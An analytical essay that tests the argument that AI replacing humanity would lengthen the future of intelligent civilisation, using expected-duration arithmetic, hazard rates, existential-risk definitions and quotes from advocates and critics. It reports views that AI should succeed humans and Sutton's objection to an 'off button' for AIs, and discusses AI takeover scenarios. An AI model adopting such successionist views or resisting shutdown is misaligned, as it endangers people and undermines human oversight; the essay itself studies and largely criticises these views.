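# Would replacement by AI lengthen the future of intelligent civilisation?

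## What does the argument claim?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might one day replace humanity. Replacement means that humanity ends, by violence, decline or choice, and AI systems carry on a civilisation. Much of the writing on AI risk treats this as a catastrophe as bad as an asteroid impact that kills everyone. Some people object that replacement, unlike the asteroid, would leave something that can think, build and plan. A few go further and argue that machines may be hardier than people, so their civilisation could last longer than humans would have managed alone, and that the extra time would make up for some or all of the loss.

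A successor is an AI system, or a group of them, that continues civilisation after humans are gone. An intelligent civilisation is any lasting society of beings that reason, build and plan, whatever they are made of. The beings need not be conscious, so a society of machines that felt nothing would qualify.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some disasters that would end humanity would spare machines. (Fact)
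2. Successors could outlive their makers. (Fact)
3. So the expected duration of intelligent civilisation is longer with replacement than without it. (Fact, inferred from 1 and 2)
4. The continuation of such a civilisation is valuable. (Value)
5. So replacement is, to that extent, a benefit. (Value, inferred from 3 and 4)

The first three lines are factual claims that a forecaster could assess without holding any moral views. The conclusion also depends on the fourth, which is a moral claim. Evidence for the first three does not support the fourth, so even proof that machines could run for a billion years would not settle whether it would be good if they did.

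Premise 1 is easy to grant as worded, since it needs only one example, and a germ that kills every human would not harm a computer. It is less clear how much of the total danger the premise covers. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Bostrom (2002) ranked the sudden disasters that could end intelligent life on Earth, roughly by probability and only as a basis for discussion. He put an engineered germ fifth, below the deliberate misuse of self-replicating nanoscale robots, nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we may be living, and a badly programmed superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human). The shutdown would destroy the machines too, and the nanoscale robots and the nuclear war might. Further down, he listed a physics accident that sets off a bubble of destruction expanding at the speed of light, which would destroy everything it reached, including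 the machines.

Premise 1 helps the argument only if the machines can already look after themselves when the disaster comes. According to a post on OUPblog, the blog of Oxford University Press, AI for now exists only as information in hardware that humans build and maintain. To exist on its own, it would need robots to repair that hardware, recycle its materials and mine for replacements, and the whole system would have to adapt as its surroundings changed. Until such a system exists, a plague that left every data centre intact would still end any AI running there once the power failed or the spare parts ran out.

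If they can, premise 2 has some appeal. The same post notes that in about a billion years the Sun will begin to expand and the Earth will soon become too hot for life, and it raises the question of whether civilisation could outlast the habitable Solar System in the form of AI. It leaves the question open, contrasting the robustness of the biosphere, in which vast numbers of molecular machines work in parallel and back each other up, with the speed of computer chips and the absence of any fixed limit on the size of an artificial brain.

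Even so, premise 3 does not follow from premises 1 and 2 as they stand, because they are about what could happen and premise 3 is about an average. Deriving it would also require estimates of how likely the machines are to survive their first years alone, how likely each kind of disaster is, and how often a disaster would wipe out the machines but not people.

### Expected duration

The expected duration of a civilisation is the average of its possible lengths, each weighted by its probability. The median is the length it has an even chance of exceeding. The two are close for most everyday quantities, but they can be very far apart for the length of the future, because a small chance of an enormous future can greatly raise the average without changing the median.

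The figures in the table are invented, and serve only to show the arithmetic.

| Future | Possible lengths | Expected duration | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans without AI | 10,000 years, for certain | 10,000 years | 10,000 years |
| Replacement by AI | 90% chance of 100 years, 10% chance of 1,000,000 years | 100,090 years | 100 years |
| Humans aided by AI | 80% chance of 10,000 years, 20% chance of 1,000,000 years | 208,000 years | 10,000 years |
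| Extinction of both | none | 0 years | 0 years |

In the first two rows, replacement makes the expected duration ten times longer (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,090) and the median a hundred times shorter. Someone who accepted premise 3 on these figures would also have to accept that, after replacement, civilisation would most probably end within a century. The premise is also very sensitive to the small probability that the machines last a million years. With these lengths, replacement gives a longer expected duration than 10,000 years of humanity only if that probability is above about 1%. Nobody can measure such a probability to within a percentage point, so whether replacement comes out ahead may depend on a guess.

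The average, or expected duration, is the right figure for anyone who thinks that two million years of civilisation are twice as good as one million, and that a one-in-ten chance of a good is worth a tenth of it. A cautious person may reject the second assumption and refuse a gamble in which civilisation usually lasts only a hundred years. Expected duration also measures only time, so it counts a billion years with one machine running the same as a billion years with a galaxy full of minds.

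### Longer than what?

The table has four rows because the argument often doesn't specify what the future under replacement would be longer than. On the table's invented figures, intelligent civilisation lasts much longer if AI replaces humans than if humans continue without AI, but only half as long as if humans continue with AI's help. Replacement also gives a longer future than the extinction of both humans and AI, since that would leave no intelligent civilisation.

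Apart from extinction, humans without AI are the comparison most favourable to the argument, because they would face germs, wars and exhausted resources with only the tools they have now. But replacement requires AI that can run a civilisation unaided, and in a world with such AI, humans without it are no longer the obvious alternative. An AI that can mine, build and plan for itself could presumably also detect a pandemic early or design a vaccine. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) raise this objection to their own proposal in *Human Extinction and AI*, a paper on how to make artificial heirs for a dying humanity. They note that one might use the technology to prevent the catastrophe instead.

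If it worked, humans could have the same long tail of possible futures that the argument applies only to machines. *Charting the precipice* examines the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to very low levels if humanity gets through the present period, leaving a very long future in expectation. The report warns that this hypothesis may need a number of assumptions. But anyone who makes those assumptions for machines needs a reason not to make them for humans aided by machines, and in the table a one-in-five chance of getting through is enough to put the aided humans ahead.

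A more general objection compares replacement with a future in which humans and self-sufficient machines live side by side. In that future, intelligent civilisation ends only when both are gone. If the humans would last until date H and the machines until date M, civilisation lasts until the later date, max(H, M), which cannot come before M. Removing the humans therefore lengthens the total only if their presence would make M earlier. It might, since people could switch the machines off, keep them from ever becoming self-sufficient, or start a war that destroys both. To answer the objection, an advocate of replacement has to argue for something of that kind. It is not enough to show that machines are tougher than people, because the machines are present in both futures.

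If the alternative is that both humans and AI go extinct, any successor that lasts even a week makes the future longer. Premise 3 is then true but nearly trivial. It would be a mistake to establish the premise for this comparison and then assume it holds for the others.

### Is replacement an existential catastrophe?

*Existential Risks* also introduced the term "existential risk" into this debate, according to *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, which compares the main definitions. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

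Whether replacement meets the first half of the definition depends on whether a machine can count as life, since an AI built on Earth originates from Earth and is by hypothesis intelligent. If a machine cannot count as life, replacement is an existential catastrophe by the first half alone, however good the machines' civilisation is. If it can, Earth-originating intelligent life survives the replacement, which is then an existential catastrophe only under the second half, if the machines would achieve far less than Earth's intelligent life could have achieved.

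Bostrom sometimes describes the risk as one to humankind alone and sometimes includes its successors. In the sentence after the definition, he describes an existential risk as one in which "humankind as a whole is imperiled". *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), treats that as a second, narrower definition, about *Homo sapiens* in particular. Yet he had earlier taken a global risk to affect humankind "and our successors". His catalogue of risks also places superintelligence in two categories. A badly programmed superintelligence appears among the "bangs", disasters in which Earth-originating intelligent life dies out suddenly; the example is a machine that turns the solar system into a giant calculating device to solve a mathematical problem. A flawed superintelligence appears again among the "shrieks", in which some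 form of posthuman existence comes about but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable.

Later definitions only shift the difficulty. Bostrom's 2012 revision, which *Clarifying existential risks* also quotes, refers to potential for "desirable future development", so classifying replacement requires first deciding whether a machine future is desirable. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but he wants "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to, as *Are existential risks just about humanity* reports. A successor would then be part of humanity only if it could act on moral reasons. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) notes Bostrom's wider wording but deliberately keeps to humanity, so it counts human extinction as an existential catastrophe whoever comes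 after.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, also discusses whether to define such a catastrophe as a loss of expected value or as a loss of potential. Replacement could count as a catastrophe under one definition but not the other. A successor might raise the expected value of the future by making an early end less likely, but permanently rule out the best futures that humans could have reached.

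So the argument cannot succeed or fail by definition, and premise 4 needs its own justification. I think Finneron-Burns's *‘Humanity’* is right that what we mean by humanity depends on what we value about humans, and that our reasons for preventing its extinction often depend on that meaning.

### Three strengths of the conclusion

People draw at least three different conclusions from these premises, and they need very different amounts of support.

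The weakest claim is that if AI destroys us, not everything is lost. This does not need premise 3, because it does not compare how long civilisations would last. It does need a mild form of premise 4, on which the continuation has some positive worth, and it needs the AI that destroyed humanity to count as a successor. A solar system rebuilt as one calculator would be the work of something intelligent, but it would hardly be a society. Lavazza and Vilaça are more hopeful about a hostile superintelligence. They argue that such a "super-successor" would incorporate much of what humans have been and done, because humans would have created and educated it, though we cannot know whether it would be the heir we would have wanted. They add that an AI might destroy humanity, perhaps by accident, without seeking all the world's computing resources, which would leave room for other artificial successors.

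A stronger claim is that an AI takeover is less bad than an equally probable disaster that leaves no one. This compares a takeover with the extinction of both humans and machines, so premise 3 again needs almost no defence. If both disasters kill every living human, they differ only in their aftermath. The claim then fails in two cases. In the first, the machines' future is worse than nothing, for instance because it contains a great deal of suffering. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* argues in general that the value of preventing human extinction depends on how we go extinct and on what the world would otherwise have become. In the second, the other disaster does not leave the world empty for good. Harling (2020), in *X-risks to all life v. to humans*, observes that if a disaster spares other life, there is some chance that intelligence will evolve again. That chance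 remains after a plague, but a takeover might remove it, because the machines would control the planet.

This ranking also doesn't require any fondness for machines. A comment on *Not all x-risk is the same* treats the end of all life on Earth as worse than a disaster caused by artificial general intelligence. Its reason, which is not evidence for premise 4, is that an AI that destroyed humanity might deal differently with intelligent life elsewhere.

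The strongest conclusion is that we should bring replacement about. It needs every premise. Premise 3 must hold even against humans aided by AI, the hardest comparison, because that is the future we would be giving up. For premise 4, the added machine years must be worth enough to outweigh the human years lost and any harm the transition does to people now alive. The conclusion also needs an unlisted moral principle, that a better outcome is sufficient reason to end humanity. Premise 5 is only that replacement is a benefit "to that extent", so replacement could still be dreadful on balance.

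One can accept much of the argument without wanting AI to replace humans. Lavazza and Vilaça hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and should be preserved. They want successors that are at least conscious or rational, but only for the case where human extinction is coming anyway. They are thinking of a slow threat, such as a worsening climate, because a sudden one would leave time to activate only a small number of successors prepared beforehand. They see the durability of machines as a reason to have successors ready, but not as a reason to hasten human replacement.

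The simplest Doomsday argument that Bostrom describes starts from the premise that each of us can be treated as a random sample from all the observers in some suitable class. If very many observers were still to come, we should not expect to find ourselves so early, so the argument's conclusion is that such a future is less likely than we thought. This bears on the factual premises because the expected duration of any civilisation, human or machine, depends heavily on the probability of a very long future. If machine successors belong to the class, a Doomsday argument would lower that probability.

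## Who has argued for replacement, and how far do they rely on a longer future?

People who welcome replacement mostly give three kinds of reason. Some say that machines could outlast us or leave the Earth. Some say that machines might be happier, wiser or more capable than we are. Others say that replacement will happen anyway.

Only the appeal to survival needs premise 3, that replacement lengthens the expected duration of intelligent civilisation. Someone who appeals to merit could accept a shorter future if it were good enough. And if replacement is inevitable, there is no possible future without it to use as a comparison.

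### Moravec and Leslie

The title of the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) refers to intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that "this is the end", because our genes, after four billion years of competing with one another, "have finally outsmarted themselves". He was not gloomy about this, because he expected "the children of our minds" to flourish. Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes another passage, in which Moravec calls the machines "ourselves in more potent form".

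In these passages, Moravec treats replacement as inevitable and the machines as our children. Parents expect their children to outlive them and don't usually regard that as a loss. But they take comfort in the child's living on at all, and Moravec doesn't claim here that the machines would last longer than humans would have without them.

The philosopher John Leslie reported in *The end is nigh* (1996), an article for Times Higher Education, that several AI researchers thought it might be good if computers replaced "absolutely all of us". On their view, the computers could be smarter, happier and longer-lived than humans. Leslie wrote that at least one expert had announced that he was working towards such a replacement, but did not name any of these people.

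"Longer-lived" describes the lifespan of each computer, not how long their civilisation would last, so it does not state premise 3. A society of long-lived members can still destroy itself early, and humanity has lasted hundreds of thousands of years although its members die within decades. In Leslie's report, then, long life is one of the machines' merits, alongside happiness and intelligence.

Leslie himself thought it "far from clear" that computers, however smart, would ever be truly conscious and so have lives worth living. This is an objection to premise 4, so a longer future would not answer it. He did care about the continuation of intelligent life, and in the same article he attacked ethical theories on which its extinction would be no tragedy. Three years later, in *Risking human extinction* (1999), he listed the complete replacement of humans by computers among the threats to humankind,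 alongside nuclear war and new diseases, and noted again that some people thought it desirable.

### Sutton, Faggella and Musk

Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta is probably the most eminent current advocate. He is a Turing Award winner known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards. According to Truthdig, he calls the succession to AI "inevitable" and says "we should not resist" it, though the machines may displace us from existence.

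The advice doesn't follow from the prediction. If replacement is certain, resisting it is pointless, but it could still be bad. If resistance might at least delay or redirect replacement, someone who advises against resisting needs to explain why replacement is acceptable.

Sutton gives reasons elsewhere. He told Jacobin, in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), that biological extinction is "not the point", because humanity's understanding, intelligence and perhaps consciousness "can go on without meat humans". Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, quoting a Wall Street Journal essay, reports that he compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". David A. Price, who wrote the essay,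 calls people with such views "cheerful apocalyptics", as Landymore notes in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.

The claim that intelligence can go on without us supports only the weakest conclusion, that not everything would be lost. A longer future is therefore at most an extra point in Sutton's argument. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, replying to Sutton and the Google co-founder Larry Page in the same Jacobin article, called what they want "playing dice with humanity's future".

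Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, relies much more openly on merit. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on building a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Successionism is the view that AI should, or may rightly, take humanity's place, and Samuel calls the people who hold it successionists. The audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Not everyone there accepted the label, and one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, argued that AI should remain a tool.

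Faggella asked the audience to think of consciousness as a flame and humanity as the torch now carrying it. He suggested that if AI could spread the flame much further, and have experiences of bliss that we can't imagine, perhaps we should let it. He stressed how far the flame might spread and how good the new experiences might be, though one could also make a survival argument, since a sturdier torch is less likely to go out. Kulveit quotes an earlier remark in which Faggella wrote that "if it's dumb apes forever", that would be "a dumbass ending for earth life". He finds even an endless human future disappointing, so proof that humans would outlast machines would presumably not change his mind.

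After the talk, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be okay if no humans survived, because the AIs had been trained on human text and in that sense the human spirit would live on. Like Moravec, he was appealing to inheritance.

Other recent statements lean on inevitability. Vox describes effective accelerationism, a movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022, as faith in the universe's drive towards ever more intelligent systems. Verdon has written that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Kulveit also quotes an essay by Matthew Barnett and two co-authors in which the only real choice left to us is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. (Barnett's moral arguments, like those of the philosopher Derek Shiller, concern the value of the successors' own lives, while the philosopher John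 Danaher has argued that artificial offspring could add meaning to ours.)

Elon Musk comes closest to the idea of leaving the Earth. On 5 October 2026 he wrote on X that propagating superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that runs when a computer starts, loads the main system and passes control to it. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces the post and several reactions. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, concluded that Musk was "ready to replace humans with machines", and Dean Ball of OpenAI read Musk as saying that we are building a successor species.

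That is a natural reading, since a bootloader is no longer needed once the main system is running, but Musk didn't say what should become of the humans. He had earlier objected to a takeover by digital minds, and Vox recalls that Page accused him of "speciesism" for it in 2015. The post fits a survival argument, since spreading to other stars would protect a civilisation against the loss of any one planet, but Musk treats the spreading itself as the success. A superintelligence that reached other stars and died out soon afterwards would still meet his condition as he worded it.

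### How often do people give the survival argument?

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first posted in December 2025, allows a rough count. The study used language models to summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI in 491 of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews. The 493 episodes came out between April 2018 and March 2026, and two were unavailable.

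Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, then separately identified the speaker's conclusions and premises in each summary, and labelled every premise as a present fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. They also added unstated premises that the speaker's conclusions needed. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared the two versions and decided on the final one. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation. Finally, the models grouped chains that relied on the same causal story.

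Of the 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, 209 concerned existential risk. These are the groups of chains that bear most closely on replacement:

| Line of reasoning | Attitude to the risk | Chains | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves other existential threats for humanity | Optimistic | 6 | 5 |
| AI carries Earth-origin life beyond Earth | Optimistic | 4 | 4 |
| Spreading life with AI's help reduces extinction risk | Optimistic | 2 | 2 |
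| Extinction by AI is less bad than a biological extinction | Optimistic | 1 | 1 |
| AI makes humans obsolete and becomes the successor species | Pessimistic | 7 | 6 |
| Machines outlast biological humans | Pessimistic | 2 | 2 |

Only a handful of speakers give the survival argument, and they don't usually use it to argue for replacement. In the four chains about carrying life beyond Earth, machines can hibernate, repair themselves and reproduce synthetic life, so something of humanity would continue even if biological humans died. The two chains about reducing extinction risk involve sending synthetic life and stored DNA to other planets. In both groups the machines serve as a backup, much like the artificial heirs that Lavazza and Vilaça propose, and don't need to replace anyone. The six chains in which AI protects humanity describe humans aided by AI, which is the hardest comparison for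 premise 3.

Speakers on both sides also claim that machines are more durable than people. Some find it reassuring that machines could carry on after us, while two others use much the same claim in a pessimistic case in which biological intelligence is only a brief phase. They could agree completely about premise 2 and still disagree about premise 4. Koçak and colleagues found that values accounted for only 11.1% of the root disagreements about existential risk (those that don't depend on another disagreement), compared with 40.1% for causal claims and 25.7% for forecasts. But they describe the dispute over whether AI is our protector or our successor as involving both forecasts and evaluations.

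The numbers are too small, and the guests of one podcast too unusual, to estimate how common these opinions are among AI researchers. But only a minority of people seem to make the survival argument, even when they talk about AI for hours.

### Does "successionism" name the right group?

In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres objects to the label "AI successionism" because it covers only people who want machines built from scratch to displace us. Torres argues that many others in Silicon Valley want posthumans who are "extensions of us", meaning people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers. Torres thinks this would also end the human species, and that readers who hear only about successionists will miss how many people want a posthuman takeover.

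In the first step of the argument, people create or become a new posthuman species, and in the second, that species replaces humanity. Someone who wants only the first step holds what Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres finds this view implausible because posthumans would have no use for ordinary humans and would want the resources humans consume.

Torres is right that there are two groups, and Samuel met members of both at the symposium. One biologist hoped to merge humans with AI and expected only a select group of people to make it through. The claim that everyone who wants posthumans favours extinction is harder to accept. Torres cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that digital human minds might someday help humanity overcome its physical limits. But Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out. Someone who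 expects humans and posthumans to live side by side may be wrong about what will happen without wanting humans to disappear.

The distinction also matters for the length of the future. If an uploaded mind is still the person it came from, people could become as durable as machines without dying out, and there would be less reason to replace them with machines built from scratch. If it is only a copy, it is a successor like any other AI. Moravec blurs this distinction when he calls machines that we would build "ourselves in more potent form".

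### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit argues that successionism appeals to people because it relieves discomfort. Most people who build advanced AI know the basic argument that we might not stay in control of minds much more powerful than ours, yet they work on such minds anyway, and almost everyone wants to see themselves as a hero. They may also feel sad about becoming obsolete, dread a catastrophe, want to be on the winning side, or find it hard to square the danger with technology's long record of making life better. A story in which AI is our worthy heir eases these discomforts. People keep recombining old ideas, and a combination that relieves the discomfort can spread whether or not it is true. Kulveit expects those closest to the work to feel the most pressure.

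He sorts the ideas for such a story into four groups: those that belittle humanity, those that raise the moral standing of AI, those that make succession look inevitable, and those that celebrate power. None of the groups is about machines lasting longer. His list is not a full survey, but it fits what Sutton and Faggella say.

Kulveit explains why these views spread and sets aside whether they are true, though he also says he thinks them false and dangerous. His explanation can't show that they are false. One could also explain the fear of AI by the thrill of knowing something terrible that others have missed, and that wouldn't show that AI is safe. But if AI researchers would come to believe in worthy successors whether or not such successors were likely, the number of researchers who believe in them is little evidence that they are likely. The researchers' arguments are unaffected.

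In an appendix, Kulveit separately objects to the views themselves. One objection is that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then treat it as support for whatever succession would happen if we did nothing to prevent it. Someone could make the same mistake in moving from premise 2, that successors could outlive us, to premise 3.

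## Would a machine civilisation last longer than a human one?

A commenter on an online forum used figures from the philosopher Toby Ord to estimate how often a disaster might wipe out both humanity and AI. In 2020 Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 6, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). He put the chance of one caused by "unaligned" AI, roughly AI that does not share human aims, at 1 in 10. The commenter subtracted the AI risk from the total (1/6 − 1/10 = 1/15) and concluded that a disaster fatal to both humans and machines should happen about once every 1,500 years.

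The commenter argued that such a disaster is quite likely. But a total risk of 1 in 6 per century implies an expected wait of only 600 years before a disaster, so the same calculation can look like evidence for premise 3, that replacement lengthens the future. If AI takes over and keeps civilisation going, civilisation seems to gain 900 years.

The commenter gets those 900 years by no longer counting an AI takeover as the end of civilisation. Every other danger is left unchanged, so none of the gain comes from machines being tougher than people. Humans who never built dangerous AI, or who built it safely, would face the same remaining risk of 1 in 15 and could also expect 1,500 years.

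The sum also depends on successors always surviving the takeover. On Ord's figures, the first catastrophe comes after 600 years on average, and there is a 60% chance that AI causes it. If the machines then have a probability q of founding a civilisation that lasts 1,500 years on average, the expected total is 600 + 0.6 × q × 1,500, or 600 + 900q years. If q is 0.3, that is 870 years.

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that Ord's total includes collapses and dystopias from which humanity never recovers, as well as extinctions, and that it is unclear which kinds of AI disaster his 1 in 10 covers. People living miserably under an AI's control have lost their future in Ord's sense, but the AI has not replaced them.

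The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same for ever, which Ord himself rejects. In *The Precipice*, the book that contains the estimates, he expects the dangerous period to last no more than a few centuries, because humanity will either learn self-control or succumb. A few years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, he judged that the existential risk from climate change had fallen and that the nuclear risk had risen. He had also warned that each of his original estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. If the 1 in 15 is off by that much, the 1,500 years could be anything from 500 to 4,500.

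### The break-even condition

The hazard rate is the probability per year that a civilisation ends, given that it has lasted until then. If the rate is h every year, a civilisation survives the current year with probability 1 − h, and its prospects are then the same as before. So the expected duration E, counting the current year, satisfies E = 1 + (1 − h)E, which gives E = 1/h. A hazard rate of 0.1% a year means an expected duration of 1,000 years. The median is shorter, at about 0.69/h, or 690 years.

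Now suppose replacement happens today. With probability q the takeover leaves a civilisation that can keep itself going, with a hazard of s a year. Otherwise everything ends at once. The expected duration is then q/s, compared with 1/h for humans, so replacement lengthens the future only if

q > s/h.

If the machines' hazard is a tenth of ours, they need better than a one-in-ten chance of getting established. If their hazard is the same as ours, no value of q is high enough. The forum calculation has equal hazards if it compares the machines with humans who don't have dangerous AI, since both then face a risk of 1 in 15 per century.

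The figures below are illustrations, not estimates.

| Future | Chance of surviving the transition | Hazard per year afterwards | Expected duration | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans without AI | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 years | 37% |
| Replacement by AI | 0.3 | 0.01% | 3,000 years | 27% |
| Humans aided by AI | 0.8 | 0.02% | 4,000 years | 65% |

Replacement passes the test against humans without AI, because 0.3 is well above 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. But for roughly the first 1,300 years, the human civilisation is more likely to still exist than the machine one. Humans aided by AI do better than the machines on both measures, even though their yearly hazard is twice as high, because they are much more likely to survive the transition. To beat them, the machines would need q above 0.4.

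These calculations treat s as known. Suppose instead that s has a 90% chance of being 1% a year, a 9% chance of being 0.01%, and a 1% chance of being 0.0001%. The expected durations in the three cases are 100 years, 10,000 years and a million years, and the weighted average is about 11,000 years. More than 90% of that average comes from the least likely case. Averaging the hazards first would give about 0.9% a year, and so an expected duration of only 111 years.

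It can get worse. If the hazard is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and 1% a year, the expected duration is infinite, because the values very close to zero contribute without limit. The same is true on the human side, so an advocate who allows for a small chance of nearly immortal machines needs a reason to deny humans the same chance. (One attraction of the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's estimate of duration is that it needs only a thing's present age and no hazard rate.)

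### Which dangers would machines escape?

When the individual dangers are small, the total hazard is roughly their sum, so we can take each danger separately and ask whether machines would face less of it.

Machines have their clearest advantage in pandemics, which would put them at risk only if they still depended on people. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, studied how an AI might kill everyone with the help of an engineer and a mathematician. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* he reports that they thought a designed combination of pathogens could come close to 100% lethality, but would struggle to reach communities that isolated themselves. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

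Machines would have less of an advantage over humans aided by AI. Ord notes that several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, when the previous record was ten years, and he hopes that routine genetic sequencing of waste water or airport air could catch a new disease before anyone has symptoms. He also expects language models to increase the danger by helping more people to make pathogens. Malicious software would be a form of contagion for machines, and near-identical copies might share the same weaknesses.

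Machines would probably also survive extreme heating better than humans. Vermeer's team concluded that ordinary climate change would not drive humanity extinct, but that a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people. Machines could presumably work in heat that would kill us, although they would be harder to cool.

An asteroid impact that darkened the sky would ruin harvests, but machines don't need food, and if they had a power source other than sunlight, the dark might hardly affect them. But this advantage is worth very little because the risk is so small. Ord argues that natural dangers must be very unlikely to end humanity in any one century, given how long we have survived them. If the natural risk of extinction were even 0.001% a year, our species would have had only about a 14% chance of lasting the 200,000 years it has.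 Escaping every natural danger would therefore make little difference to the 0.1% annual risk in the illustration. Machines have no comparable record, since no AI has yet survived a year without people.

A machine civilisation may, however, be more vulnerable to nuclear war than a human one. Vermeer's team doubted that all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads would kill everyone, even with the fallout and nuclear winter, because people are too numerous and too spread out. Ord knows of no scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction, though he expects the arsenals to grow. A war that destroyed the power grids and factories could end a machine civilisation, because computers need electricity, but human survivors could farm without it and might rebuild. The forum commenter also thought computing infrastructure more brittle than humanity, but the subtraction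 leaves out disasters that would destroy the machines and that people could have survived if they had not been replaced.

Losing supply chains is the danger that machines look least able to survive. Humans lived for most of their history without mines or factories, but machines need both, and no machine economy runs its own today. However, Vermeer's team thought that an AI could not wipe out humanity unless it could operate without human support, because it would have to keep acting after society began to collapse. An AI that had deliberately killed everyone would therefore already be somewhat self-sufficient, which raises q for that kind of takeover. But killing the last survivors might take only years, while a lasting civilisation has to replace its parts for millennia. An AI that caused human extinction by accident, or was left running after a plague killed everyone, need not have been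 self-sufficient at all.

The astronomer Michael Garrett is more worried about conflict. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), he argues that rival groups will turn AI into a weapon before it becomes superintelligent. He warns that its speed could escalate a conflict far beyond what anyone intended, possibly into a nuclear war that destroys both biological and artificial civilisation. In an article for The Conversation, he describes competing military systems destroying everything, "including the AI systems themselves".

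Removing humans would end wars between humans, but several AIs with incompatible goals could still fight over energy or materials. A single AI in charge of everything would have no rivals, but any serious mistake it made would affect the whole civilisation. Humans have at least lived with nuclear weapons since 1945 without destroying themselves, though they have come close. According to *The Precipice*, leaders at the time of the Cuban Missile Crisis put the chance of nuclear war at between 10% and 50%. Nobody knows how often powerful AIs would go to war with one another.

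Machines might also not aim to last. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) rejects the idea that a rational AI would never expand into space, on the grounds that what is rational depends on one's goals. An AI that aimed to preserve life or knowledge would have good reason to spread. By the same reasoning, an AI built to solve one mathematical problem has no reason to keep a society running once it has the solution. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if you still exist, but this gives an AI a reason to protect only itself, not a civilisation, and only until it achieves the goal. Most people want to go on living and many want children, so humans start with some inclination to continue, however unreliable.

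The last danger on the list is the end of the Earth's habitability, in about a billion years. Machines have an advantage here. Garrett concedes that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space travel, even on long journeys in harsh conditions, and he mentions Breakthrough Starshot, a project studying how to send very light electronic probes to the nearest star. But a civilisation has an even chance of lasting a billion years only if its average hazard is below about one in a billion per year. At the successors' illustrative hazard of 0.01% a year, something else would almost certainly end their civilisation long before the ageing Sun made the Earth uninhabitable.

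Spreading out could lower the hazard, since a disaster on one planet might leave the others unharmed. If ten settlements each had an independent one-in-ten chance of dying out in a given century, the chance of losing all of them in that century would be one in ten billion. Garrett makes this point about biological species, so it applies to humans who manage to leave the Earth as much as to machines. The calculation also assumes that the dangers are independent, but a software flaw or a war could reach every settlement at once.

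Much of the risk that Ord doesn't attribute to AI lies outside this list. He gave about 1 in 30 to unforeseen dangers of human making and about 1 in 50 to a group that includes dystopias, nanotechnology and radical scientific experiments. Together these make roughly 1 in 19, most of the 1 in 15 in the forum calculation. Adding engineered pandemics, which he rated about as risky as either, brings the total above 1 in 15, so the forum's subtraction is only approximate. We can't know whether machines would survive the unforeseen dangers.

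### The silent sky

If other civilisations exist, some may already have built AI, and their fate would be better evidence than any of this. The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) has found no signs of other civilisations in about sixty years.

Garrett thinks AI could explain why we have not heard from other civilisations. He expects AI to advance much faster than the ability to settle other planets, so that almost every technical civilisation suffers an AI disaster while it still lives on only one planet. He concludes that such civilisations typically last 100 to 200 years. In The Conversation he suggests less than 100 years, roughly the time from 1960, when humans could first exchange signals between the stars, to 2040, when he guesses superintelligence will arrive.

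Garrett uses the Drake equation to test this against our failure to detect other civilisations. The equation estimates N, the number of civilisations now transmitting in our galaxy, by multiplying the rate at which stars form by the chances that a star has suitable planets and that life, intelligence and technology arise there, and then by L, the number of years for which a civilisation transmits. With optimistic values for everything else, Garrett gets N ≈ 0.01L. If L is 100 to 200 years, there would be only one or two such civilisations in the galaxy at any time, and it would not be surprising that we haven't found them.

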